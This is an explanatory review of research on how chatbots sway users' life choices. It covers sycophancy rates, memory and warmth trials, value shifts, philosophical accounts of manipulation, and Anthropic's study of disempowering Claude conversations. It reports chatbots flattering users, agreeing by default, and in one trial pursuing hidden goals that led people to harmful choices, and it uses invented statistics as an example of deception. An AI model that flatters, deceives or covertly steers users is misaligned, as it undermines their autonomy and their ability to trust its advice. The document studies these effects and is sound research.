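The challenging chatbot had the same effect, so agreement alone cannot explain this. The affirming and challenging versions both take a position on the user's view, while the neutral one presents several perspectives. An employee who has just heard "you're right to go" or "I think you're making a mistake" may find it natural to ask for another opinion. The researchers did not test this explanation.

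The participants sent about 94 messages each, so the difference is roughly one extra oracle request per person over three weeks. It also did not grow significantly from one session to the next. The chatbot's behaviour seems to influence how people ask for advice, but this trial gives no sign that an affirming chatbot makes them rely more and more on its verdicts.

### How sycophantic are the models of late 2026?

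GPT-5.5, the most recent model in these experiments, affirmed the user in 87% of the donation conversations and openly challenged nobody. The tendency to agree has therefore persisted for well over a year after the GPT-4o update. But this is one model advising on one kind of decision, and developers have since released newer models that may behave differently.

Whether models have improved is less clear. The 2025 tests of 11 models used different questions and counted only explicit affirmation, so their results are not directly comparable with the 87%. Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same questions, and their raters found GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic. The raters also scored GPT-5 lower on every other quality, including warmth and likely effectiveness, so a developer that relied on such ratings would have had reason to prefer the older model.

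Sycophancy also varies with the model and the subject. On public policy, only three of the six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested mostly followed the user's leaning. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy most often in relationship advice, and it also found that users can push a model towards validating them. If an employee argues with a chatbot's cautious first reply, its later replies may therefore become sycophantic.

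## Does the influence last, and do memory and repeated use strengthen it?

In most experiments so far, people had one conversation with a chatbot the researchers had set up. Suppose instead that the employee has talked to the same chatbot most evenings since the spring and has grown fond of it. It has a record of their quarrel with their manager in May, their eight months of savings and their partner's dislike of moving. If they now take its advice about the start-up, the reason could be what the chatbot knows about them, how often they have talked or how attached they feel.

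### Knowledge, repetition and attachment

Personalisation means using information from a profile or earlier conversations to tailor an AI's answers to the user. It can improve the advice, because a chatbot with a record of the employee's sick parent can take the health insurance into account. It can also make advice more appealing without improving it, for instance by describing the start-up as the obvious place for someone who has always liked building things.

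Repeated use could make an employee more likely to follow a chatbot's advice, even if the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations. Each conversation is another chance to hear a case for leaving, and if the chatbot's advice on minor matters works out, the employee may come to trust it on bigger decisions.

Attachment could make people more eager to return to a chatbot and more reluctant to doubt it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, describes participants who came to treat the chatbot's judgments as reliable and depended on it for advice after it had repeatedly supported them. One user asked the chatbot whether to keep living the way they had been.

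People who talk to a chatbot every evening also tell it more about themselves and may grow fonder of it, so if a survey found that heavy users follow more advice, researchers would not know why. To find out, they have to change one factor and hold the others steady.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of what a chatbot knows about its user. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing their relationships with a chatbot, on set topics such as boundaries, forgiveness and planning a difficult conversation. All of them had filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, recent life events and hobbies. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that kept nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of the earlier conversations, or one that received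 a summary of the questionnaire.

Participants noticed the personalisation, but it changed little:

| Measure | Trend over the five days | Difference with memory | Difference with a survey profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot (7-point scale) | Up 0.15 a day | None detected | None detected |
| "I would act on the advice" (7-point scale) | Up 0.08 a day | 0.34 lower after day one | 0.39 lower after day one, then a faster rise |
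| Conversation felt intimate or deep (7-point scale) | Up 0.11 a day | None detected | None detected |
| Personal details in the user's messages | Up 0.16 a day | A further rise of 0.10 a day | None detected |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Measured once | None detected | None detected |

The last row comes from a test of over-reliance. Participants had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, with a bonus that supposedly depended on every use being physically possible. An AI assistant offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions. Those who had used the version with memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average, but this result was exploratory and might not replicate. Because the task did not involve relationships, it can show whether people stop checking an AI's suggestions in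 general, but not whether they stop checking its advice about their lives.

Personalisation seems to have made people less willing to act on the advice at first. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can feel intrusive if it already has information about someone in their first conversation. This can't explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that both personalised chatbots had different instructions from the ordinary one, which may have made their advice less welcome. By the fifth day, the gap between the survey group and the people using the ordinary chatbot had shrunk by roughly half.

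Messages from people in the memory group contained an average of 3.34 personal details, compared with 3.04 in the group without personalisation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People in the memory group did not feel that their conversations were more intimate. If the difference is real, memory could lead people to disclose more, which would give the chatbot more to remember.

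The daily increases appeared in every group, so Akbulut and colleagues attribute them to repeated exposure. However, everyone had five sessions, so there was no comparison group with only one or two. The topics also changed each day, which may explain some of the increase, because advice on how to plan a difficult conversation is easier to act on than advice about what one values in a relationship. Willingness to act rose by only about a third of a point in total, and the question measured people's intentions that day, not what they did.

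### Why personal details mattered in the UK trial

In the first version of the UK advice trial, giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that the true difference is between 0.2 and 8 percentage points, so it could be negligible. The personalised chatbot did not offer more suggestions per conversation, so the number of suggestions does not explain the difference.

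The two trials gave their chatbots different information. The personalised chatbot in the UK trial received people's answers about their chosen topic, along with their demographic details and survey responses, so it had facts about the problem from the start. The Google DeepMind profile described the person in general, and a detail such as a love of hiking is little help in deciding how to confront a sister. Personal details may improve advice if they are relevant to the problem, but otherwise they only show that the chatbot has information about the person.

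The trials also measured different things. In one, participants reported their actions two to three weeks after a single conversation. In the other, they reported their intentions on the same day. Google DeepMind's researchers planned their sample to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the UK one, which was about 0.1.

Personalisation also added little in the political experiments. The evidence so far suggests that knowing more about someone makes a chatbot slightly more persuasive at most. But all of these chatbots had only a questionnaire or a few days of conversation. A commercial chatbot may have years of messages, and no trial has tested the effect of that much information.

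### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's friendliness separately from its memory. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes jokes, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest. Adding more or less of it made the chatbot warmer or colder. The researchers then had 2,028 UK adults each talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly varied whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations and whether people discussed emotional matters or politics.

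The warmer versions increased reliance by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. The reliance measure combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. Warmth had a larger effect on attachment, raising sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points. The effects peaked with moderately warm versions, and the warmest one put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth with the strongest effects.

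The subject of the conversations affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some gap is to be expected, because advice about a marriage gives people more to act on than a debate about taxes. But that does not by itself explain why the gap grew, since the subjects differed as much in the first week as in the fourth.

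Growing enjoyment of the conversations does not explain why people became more reliant. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful. Over the month, about 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder about parting from it.

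Memory again had mostly no detectable effect, even though people could tell whether the chatbot remembered them. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, but warmth had almost five times as large an effect on that measure. Even without memory, people thought the warm versions were more personalised, so people can mistake a friendly manner for knowledge about them.

The three-week trial of affirming chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues also separates attachment from memory, because the chatbots did not remember earlier sessions. People who used the affirming or neutral version still felt better understood as the weeks went by, but their intention to act on the advice did not rise over the 12 sessions. This conflicts with the daily increase in the Google DeepMind trial. The three-week trial is the better guide to whether intentions keep growing, because it had more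 sessions over a longer period. Repeated use may strengthen the bond without making each piece of advice more persuasive.

### How quickly a shift in values fades

A chatbot could also influence a decision by changing what matters to the person while they are making it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested this in *Deflecting the Value Compass* with 200 Americans, using dilemmas that people had posted online. In one, someone had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

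In each of three rounds, participants read a new dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person facing it, and completed part of a standard values questionnaire. In the second round only, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help with the reasoning and never to recommend an option or promote any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

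The questionnaire consists of short descriptions of people, which participants rate from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, because someone who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 to everything. They then combined four groups of values:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 - (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

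Self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Each multiplier is the number of descriptions in a group. A positive score means personal interests outweigh social ones, and zero means they are equal.

All four groups started with a slightly social focus, scoring between -0.29 and -0.47. After the conversations, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the group that only read a summary. The effects were small to medium, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from people caring more about self-enhancement, or getting ahead, while their ratings of concern for others barely changed.

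The shift had disappeared by the third round, in which nobody used an AI. That round typically took about six minutes, so the effect faded within the same sitting. But the round involved a different dilemma, so the experiment could not detect whether ambition would matter more to the employee again when reconsidering the start-up.

Participants' advice also resembled their own conversations with the chatbot. Rahman and colleagues compared the advice each person wrote straight after the chat with their chatbot's messages and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's distinct content words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own chat than for the other person's. The advice was also closer in meaning to the person's own chat. The longest run of shared content words averaged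 only about one and a half words, so participants were not copying. Advice did not become more alike across participants.

We can't conclude that the participants absorbed the models' values. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, and thinking about a dilemma for longer may itself change people's priorities. People who borrowed more from their chatbot did not shift more. The participants were also advising strangers, and people might respond differently when their own careers are at stake.

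A short-lived shift can still matter, because the employee could send a resignation letter during those few minutes and would still have resigned even if their values returned to normal by that evening.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last much longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. The contrast suggests that how long an effect lasts depends partly on whether the chatbot argues for a conclusion.

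### What a few weeks can reveal about years

We cannot assume that the trends in the short trials will continue. In the Google DeepMind trial, closeness averaged about 4.2 out of 7 and rose by 0.15 a day. At that rate it would reach the top of the scale in about three weeks, so the rise must slow, but five days of data do not show when. Closeness could also fall. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which people felt less drawn to a chatbot, and told it less about themselves, after seven short conversations over three weeks. Current chatbots are far more capable and may hold people's interest for longer.

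In trials, researchers also set how often people talk to a chatbot, whereas real users can stop using it or come back ten times in a night. The average effect in a trial may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on the heaviest users.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer, surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start were still the heaviest users, and they confided in it more and used it more for companionship than others did. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using the service, and the 743 who did not return may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. The study didn't measure whether anyone followed advice, and only about 7% of those who kept using chatbots described them as advisers.

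A month-long experiment can identify what causes a change in behavior, but it ends too soon to measure later effects. Observing people for a year shows which habits persist without establishing why. No one has yet spent their adult life asking a chatbot about every important decision, so neither kind of study can show the effects of doing so.

### Does AI replace friends, and with them disagreement?

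In the long term, losing other people's advice may be a bigger risk than the chatbot's own advice. A friend might remind the employee that their last job bored them just as much. The employee would miss that objection only if using a chatbot led them to consult friends less, and if those friends would have spoken up.

There is good evidence that personal use of AI can reduce contact with other people. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. This group became lonelier and ate more dinners alone than people who carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family. Zhao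 and colleagues found that people who gave up AI became less lonely and socialised more.

In Ibrahim's trial, people who used an affirming chatbot spent no less time with others than people who used a neutral one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the point above, because both chatbots could have reduced that time by the same amount.

Evidence on whom people would ask for advice is weaker. After five days with the Google DeepMind chatbot, participants were more comfortable asking it for personal advice than asking friends or experts, by about 0.6 points on a 7-point scale. Comfort with asking people had fallen since the start in the memory group and the group without personalisation, but held steady in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. The trial had no group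 without AI, so the falls might have come from spending five days thinking about strained relationships.

Observational studies cannot settle the question either. In the same four-week MIT and OpenAI trial of 981 people (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), those who talked to the chatbot for longer socialised less, but they chose how long to talk. The Character.AI users who were most engaged after a year also spent less time with people. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study in four countries that found signs of influence in both directions.

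Some people also have no one for an AI to replace. One companion user, upset about possibly losing her boyfriend, said she was talking to an AI because she felt she had no one else. And people don't automatically prefer a chatbot to a person. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which students who texted another student were more likely to keep up the habit afterwards than those who texted a chatbot.

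Friends may also disagree less than people with this worry assume. Maier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human advice also tends to match what the person asking already thinks. In their own donation experiment, only 3% of human advisers openly objected. Still, if five advisers each had a 3% chance of objecting, independently of one another, the employee would have about a 14% chance of hearing at least one objection. Asking the same chatbot five times would not provide five independent opinions.

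The donation advisers were also strangers with nothing to lose. The employee's partner would have to live on the start-up's salary, which is a reason to object that a stranger or a chatbot doesn't have. The partner also knows things the employee left out of the chat.

Interviews with young American adults suggest how people can make decisions without first hearing this kind of objection. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), one participant described using ChatGPT's agreement to gain confidence before confronting someone, so the other person's side came up only after he had made up his mind. Another researched a medication with a chatbot and later stopped taking it. Their doctor did not know how they had reached that decision, so could not question the reasoning.

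## When is the influence wrongful, and how often does that happen?

Changing someone's mind about their own life doesn't necessarily wrong them, since friends do it all the time and are often thanked for it. To show that a chatbot wronged the employee by talking them into the start-up job, we need a test that separates wrongful influence from the ordinary kind. There are at least five possible tests: whether the advice turned out badly, whether the method bypassed the employee's reasoning, whether the AI served someone else's interest, whether the employee would object on learning how the method worked, and whether the employee stopped forming their own judgments.

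### The result and the method

The outcome of a decision doesn't show whether the influence behind it was wrongful. Suppose the start-up fails in its third year and the employee loses their job. If the chatbot gave accurate figures and warned that the shares might be worthless, the employee took a reasonable gamble and lost. But if the chatbot tipped the decision by making up its claim that nine in ten people who make this move would do it again, it deceived the employee even if the start-up made them rich.

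Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum instead focus on the method, arguing in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence. A persuader appeals openly to another person's power to decide, and a coercer takes away the acceptable alternatives. A manipulator secretly exploits weaknesses in someone's thinking or emotions to steer them towards the manipulator's own ends. In one of their examples, Uber's app told drivers who tried to stop work that they were only $10 short of a round-looking total. The message exploits people's reluctance to stop just short of a goal, so it can be manipulative even if the figure is true.

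On this account, the main harm is to autonomy, the capacity to form one's own values and judgments and to act on them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser et al., 2019) argues that this harm is more fundamental than any financial loss, which would explain why the employee who got rich still has a complaint.

"Someone with your drive will regret staying" could count as hidden influence, because the employee may not notice that the flattery is working. But if the chatbot wrote that only a coward would stay after complaining so much, the employee would recognize the pressure and might still give in. A test for hidden influence alone would miss this case.

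It is also hard to apply to sycophancy. Preference training can produce a chatbot that flatters people into quitting their jobs even though nobody wanted them to, so it is unclear who the manipulator is or what their ends are.

### Whose interest the advice serves

A recruitment firm that earns a fee for each job change has a conflict of interest when its chatbot gives career advice. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the advice, but it doesn't make the advice wrongful. Human recruiters earn fees too, and some give honest advice. If the chatbot disclosed the fee, gave accurate figures and recommended a job that suited the employee, the employee would seem to have no grounds for complaint.

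A chatbot can also wrong someone even when nobody profits from the influence. A chatbot with no stake in the start-up could tell the employee that working a dull job is a waste of a life, and present this opinion as a fact that any sensible person accepts.

### Would the user object?

Another approach is to ask whether the employee would object if they knew how the chatbot had influenced them. An employee who learned that the chatbot had made up the "nine in ten" figure would probably be angry, and with good reason. But people can object for poor reasons. In one earlier experiment, participants rated the same advice as less effective when they knew that ChatGPT had written it, so an employee might object only because the advice came from an AI.

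The answer can also depend on when we ask. The same problem arises with nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed judging a nudge by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a problem with this test. After a life-changing decision, people may approve of the nudge only because it led to a change in their values. For example, the employee might value free evenings, join the start-up, and a year later care mainly about building a company. They would then be grateful for the advice, even though they would have been appalled by that life when they first asked for advice.

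Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test has no single answer for such choices, because people might be happy whichever option they take. The employee who stayed at the insurance company might be just as glad as if they had left.

### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul explains why these choices are so hard in *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the first chapter of a book on transformative experience. In Paul's example, you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it, but they say you have to be a vampire to know what it's like. Normally you would choose by imagining each life and comparing them, but you can't imagine life as a vampire. Your friends' enthusiasm is also suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

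Paul argues that some real decisions, such as whether to have a first child, have the same structure. They involve an experience that is both epistemically and personally transformative. An epistemically transformative experience teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, and a personally transformative experience changes your core preferences or how you experience being yourself. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes Paul's book on both features.

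Even a good survey could have this problem. If it correctly found that nine in ten people who left safe jobs for start-ups would do it again, start-up work may already have changed those people. Training a chatbot on thousands of resignation stories gives it far more of this testimony than any friend has heard, but doesn't solve the problem.

Paul considers such evidence relevant but incomplete. People who decide purely by how others usually respond leave their own perspective out of a decision about their own future. Paul suggests that they instead choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become. The chatbot can help the employee think about that question, but the employee has to answer it.

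Other philosophers dispute the argument. *Expecting the Unexpected* calls Paul's original version fallacious and says the later version challenges decision theory only by relying on familiar problems, so the novelty of the experience adds nothing to the challenge. A new job may also be less transformative than a first child, because the employee has worked in an office before and can imagine much of what the start-up would be like.

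Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that making a choice can itself change who someone is, even before any new experience follows. If so, the employee might become more adventurous partly by committing to the start-up, and might lose some of that change by letting a chatbot decide.

### Giving up one's own judgment

The last test is whether the user is still forming judgments. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses why this might matter. Few people would object if you trusted a friend who told you that animals can suffer. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so, even if the friend is reliable and you would gain knowledge by believing them.

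Hills's explanation is that you would lack moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of why it's wrong and give one in their own words. They can also work out the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice, and usually can't acquire them just by being told the answer. Hills argues that a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

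Suppose the employee asks whether it would be disloyal to leave now, and the chatbot correctly says no. A month later, the start-up asks them to recruit their old teammates. Understanding why leaving wasn't disloyal would help the employee judge whether recruiting would be, but if they merely accepted the chatbot's answer, they have to ask again.

Hills's argument applies only to the moral part of the decision, and how much salary to give up to escape boredom is mostly not a moral question. But the answer depends on the employee's own values, so an outside adviser has even less claim to know it.

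There are also good reasons to defer sometimes. Hills accepts that children may defer, and so may adults who have good reason to think their judgment is biased. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones argues that Peter should believe the women who tell him that someone is sexist, even when he can't see why. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), adds that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony wouldn't necessarily help us understand more. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further, arguing that testimony can produce understanding if it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential.

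People can also be wronged when they think hard about a choice. Participants in the manipulation trial by Sabour and colleagues weighed options throughout, but the chatbots with hidden goals still led many of them to harmful choices.

The tests therefore identify different wrongs, some much clearer than others. Inventing a statistic is wrong even if the job turns out well and the employee thinks carefully about it. Giving an honest verdict to someone who asked for one is much easier to defend, even if they accept it without much thought.

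### The case for giving advice

Landes and colleagues worry about people deferring to AI, but they accept that moral advice has some role, since otherwise there would be no reason to ask friends about difficult situations or read books on ethics. They consider LLMs especially poor sources to defer to, because a model's advice doesn't come from a commitment to truth or other values. A model's lack of commitment matters much less if the user weighs the reasons it gives, since an unreliable source can still offer a good reason.

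Cheng and colleagues compare chatbots with older decision aids such as the Oracle of Delphi, tarot cards and coin flips. They cite research finding that people's feelings about how a coin lands reflect what they already preferred, so the flip helps them notice what they want even if they ignore the result. Similarly, an employee who feels disappointed when a chatbot recommends staying in a job might realize they want to leave. But a chatbot leaves less room for this kind of reflection than a coin or a vague prophecy, because it gives a specific, confident answer and often agrees with the user.

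Many people also have no good human adviser. An employee whose family thinks all start-ups are scams may get better advice from a chatbot than from anyone they know. Comparing the chatbot with a wise, well-informed friend would be unfair in such cases.

Refusing to advise also influences people. If the start-up's offer expires on Friday and the chatbot says only that the employee must decide for themselves, an undecided employee will probably stay, because staying requires no action. A chatbot that refused everyone in this position would favour staying without giving any reason for it. This doesn't justify every verdict a chatbot might give.

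### One adviser for millions of people

Some harms might appear only when we look at many users together, even if each conversation is honest, open and free of any conflict of interest. If a million employees ask a million friends whether to leave a secure job, the friends will lean in different directions, and their biases will partly cancel out. If they all ask one chatbot whose answers slightly favor leaving, the bias will consistently favor resignation. If that tips the decision for 2% of them, 20,000 people will resign who would otherwise have stayed.

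Cheng and colleagues are concerned that the companies behind a few widely used systems could gain disproportionate influence over people's values, and that greater uniformity in people's decisions could itself be harmful. For example, if chatbots recommended the same profession to too many students, the graduates would all compete for the same jobs, even if the advice would have been good for any one of them.

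There is little evidence that AI is making people's life choices more alike. The studies of homogenisation that Sharma and colleagues cite in their work on Claude (discussed below) are about writing and creative ideas. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, talking to a chatbot did not make people's advice more alike.

Sycophancy may even preserve variety in people's choices, since a chatbot that agrees both with people who want to leave and with people who want to stay does not push them in the same direction. Choices are more likely to converge when models steer people toward a particular view, as the six models tested by Pradhan and colleagues did on moral dilemmas. Even then, choices would converge only if the models favoured the same side or most people used the same model.

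### How researchers looked for harm in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the main attempt to measure these harms in ordinary use. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1,499,397 randomly selected consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Anthropic applies this to someone who is deciding whether to quit a job:

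- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude gives them false ideas about how well they would suit other roles.
- **Distorted value judgments:** They start to put job titles or pay above something they care about more, such as creative fulfilment.
- **Distorted actions:** Claude writes a cover letter that stresses qualifications they are unsure about instead of their real motives, and they send it unchanged.

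Deference alone does not count as disempowerment under this definition. Losing a skill does not count either, unless people need that skill to understand the world or to judge and act by their own values.

People's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness, but whether this disempowers the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest, as the patient sees it.

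A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

The rating rules distinguish between very similar replies. If Claude recommends a job because the user said they value stability, the reply can count only towards distorted actions. If Claude recommends the job because it pays more, and the user has not said pay is a priority, the reply also counts towards distorted value judgments. If Claude asks what matters most to the user about a job offer, the rating is "none". A conversation in which the user asks across ten messages whether to apply, what to write, what to wear and when to follow up is rated "moderate" for distorted actions.

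### How often it happens

Anthropic gives these approximate rates across all conversations:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severely distorted beliefs.

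The severe rate is not the best guide to life choices, though, because for actions the "severe" rating is meant for people who hand over many decisions across their lives. An employee who let Claude decide only whether to resign would probably be rated "moderate" at most, even if it was their most important decision in a decade.

The rates also differ greatly by topic. In the paper, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, although a chart published by Anthropic shows about 9.5%. The paper's rate for health and wellness is about 5%, as is its rate for society and culture. The chart shows less than 1% for education and career, but that category covers about 38% of all conversations and presumably includes a lot of coursework and CV editing, so the rate among people asking whether to quit could be much higher.

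In most of these conversations, users had asked for what Claude gave them. Potentially distorted beliefs most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already thought, and were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. For actions, Claude most often wrote a complete message or script, which the user appeared to use with little or no change. Users seldom pushed back. Anthropic therefore describes people as voluntarily giving up their authority and Claude as going along with it. This fits poorly with the idea of hidden influence, so a search for covert tactics would miss many of these conversations.

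### Who may be more at risk

Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions they expected to make disempowerment more likely. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in about 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and treating Claude as an extreme authority in 1 in 3,900.

The worse these conditions were, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion. This doesn't show that the conditions cause the distortion. The same model also rated the conditions and the potential for distortion from the same transcript, so a message such as "you know better than me, tell me what to do" could count as a sign of both.

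Among conversations with moderate or severe dependence, about a quarter involved people who had apparently lost the support of others. Refusing to help these users could harm them the most, because they have nobody else to ask. They also have nobody to notice if Claude's advice is bad.

### Ratings and regret

The researchers separately analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. People who seemed to have acted on false beliefs also gave favourable ratings more often than average, perhaps because they didn't realise the beliefs were false. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a conversation did no harm, since people can't object to influence they haven't noticed.

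Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values. But the researchers often identified these cases because the user expressed regret, so low ratings are hardly surprising.

High ratings could also affect future models through preference training. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each and used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose among them. Picking the replies with higher scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so this reward model neither strongly encouraged the problem nor corrected it.

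In the main sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and, in some cases, acted on it. About 0.018% (1 in 5,600) contained signs that a user had acted against their values. The researchers found no such evidence for value judgments.

In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many quickly regretted it, and some felt that the message had not sounded like them. To protect privacy, the researchers read only AI-written summaries, in which the quotations are illustrative rather than exact. A user's complaint that Claude made them do something stupid is an allegation, and nobody checked whether the message ended the relationship or whether the user would have sent something just as bad without help.

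Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase also occurred within high-risk topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain it. New models may have contributed, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

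### What a transcript cannot show

The researchers checked Opus 4.5's ratings against those of a human who labelled 50 conversations, making 350 ratings in all. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is good enough to identify broad patterns, but less reassuring for rare events. The researchers deliberately included extra severe cases in the test, so it does not show how often the model wrongly labels ordinary conversations as severe.

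Even a small error rate would matter. A rate of 0.076% for severely distorted beliefs means about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly labelled 0.5% of the other conversations it rated, about 545 of those 1,140 would be false alarms, or nearly half. The method also misses some cases, because in a test on rated conversations the first filter removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

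More accurate ratings would not solve every problem, because the model has only the user's account. Suppose a woman writes that her partner reads her messages and controls her money, and Claude calls this abuse and tells her to leave. The rules could flag that reply as a potential distortion of her value judgments, even if her account is accurate and the advice protects her. They could also miss a subtle error about share options in a balanced reply to the employee.

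A single transcript also doesn't show whether the user had already decided, talked to a friend or asked Claude the same question the day before. The researchers can find out that a user later regretted what they did only if the user says so in the same conversation. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues think they have probably underestimated how often disempowerment happens. That is plausible, but they tested their detection method on only a handful of examples, so false alarms could offset some of the missed cases.

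The researchers recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations, which could reveal regrets that people never type into a chat. Interviews would be less useful for an employee whose values changed after joining the start-up, because the employee might be sincerely grateful for advice they would once have rejected.

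## Does telling users more protect them?

If people often fail to notice how a chatbot influences them, an obvious remedy is to tell them more. A notice could remind the employee that they are talking to an AI. The chatbot could show its reasoning, its level of confidence, or who pays for the ads beside its answer. A regular report could show the employee how often they ask the chatbot to decide for them.

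### Labelling the speaker as an AI

An AI label is meant to make people read a message more critically by telling them that no human expert wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

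Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed the increase by 0.1 points compared with no label, and an effect of more than 2 points either way is unlikely. Most people believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the small difference. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

Earlier findings were mixed. According to a survey of the research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in one experiment judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another, people thought the source of some advice was less competent when they learned it was an AI, but they were just as willing to use the advice.

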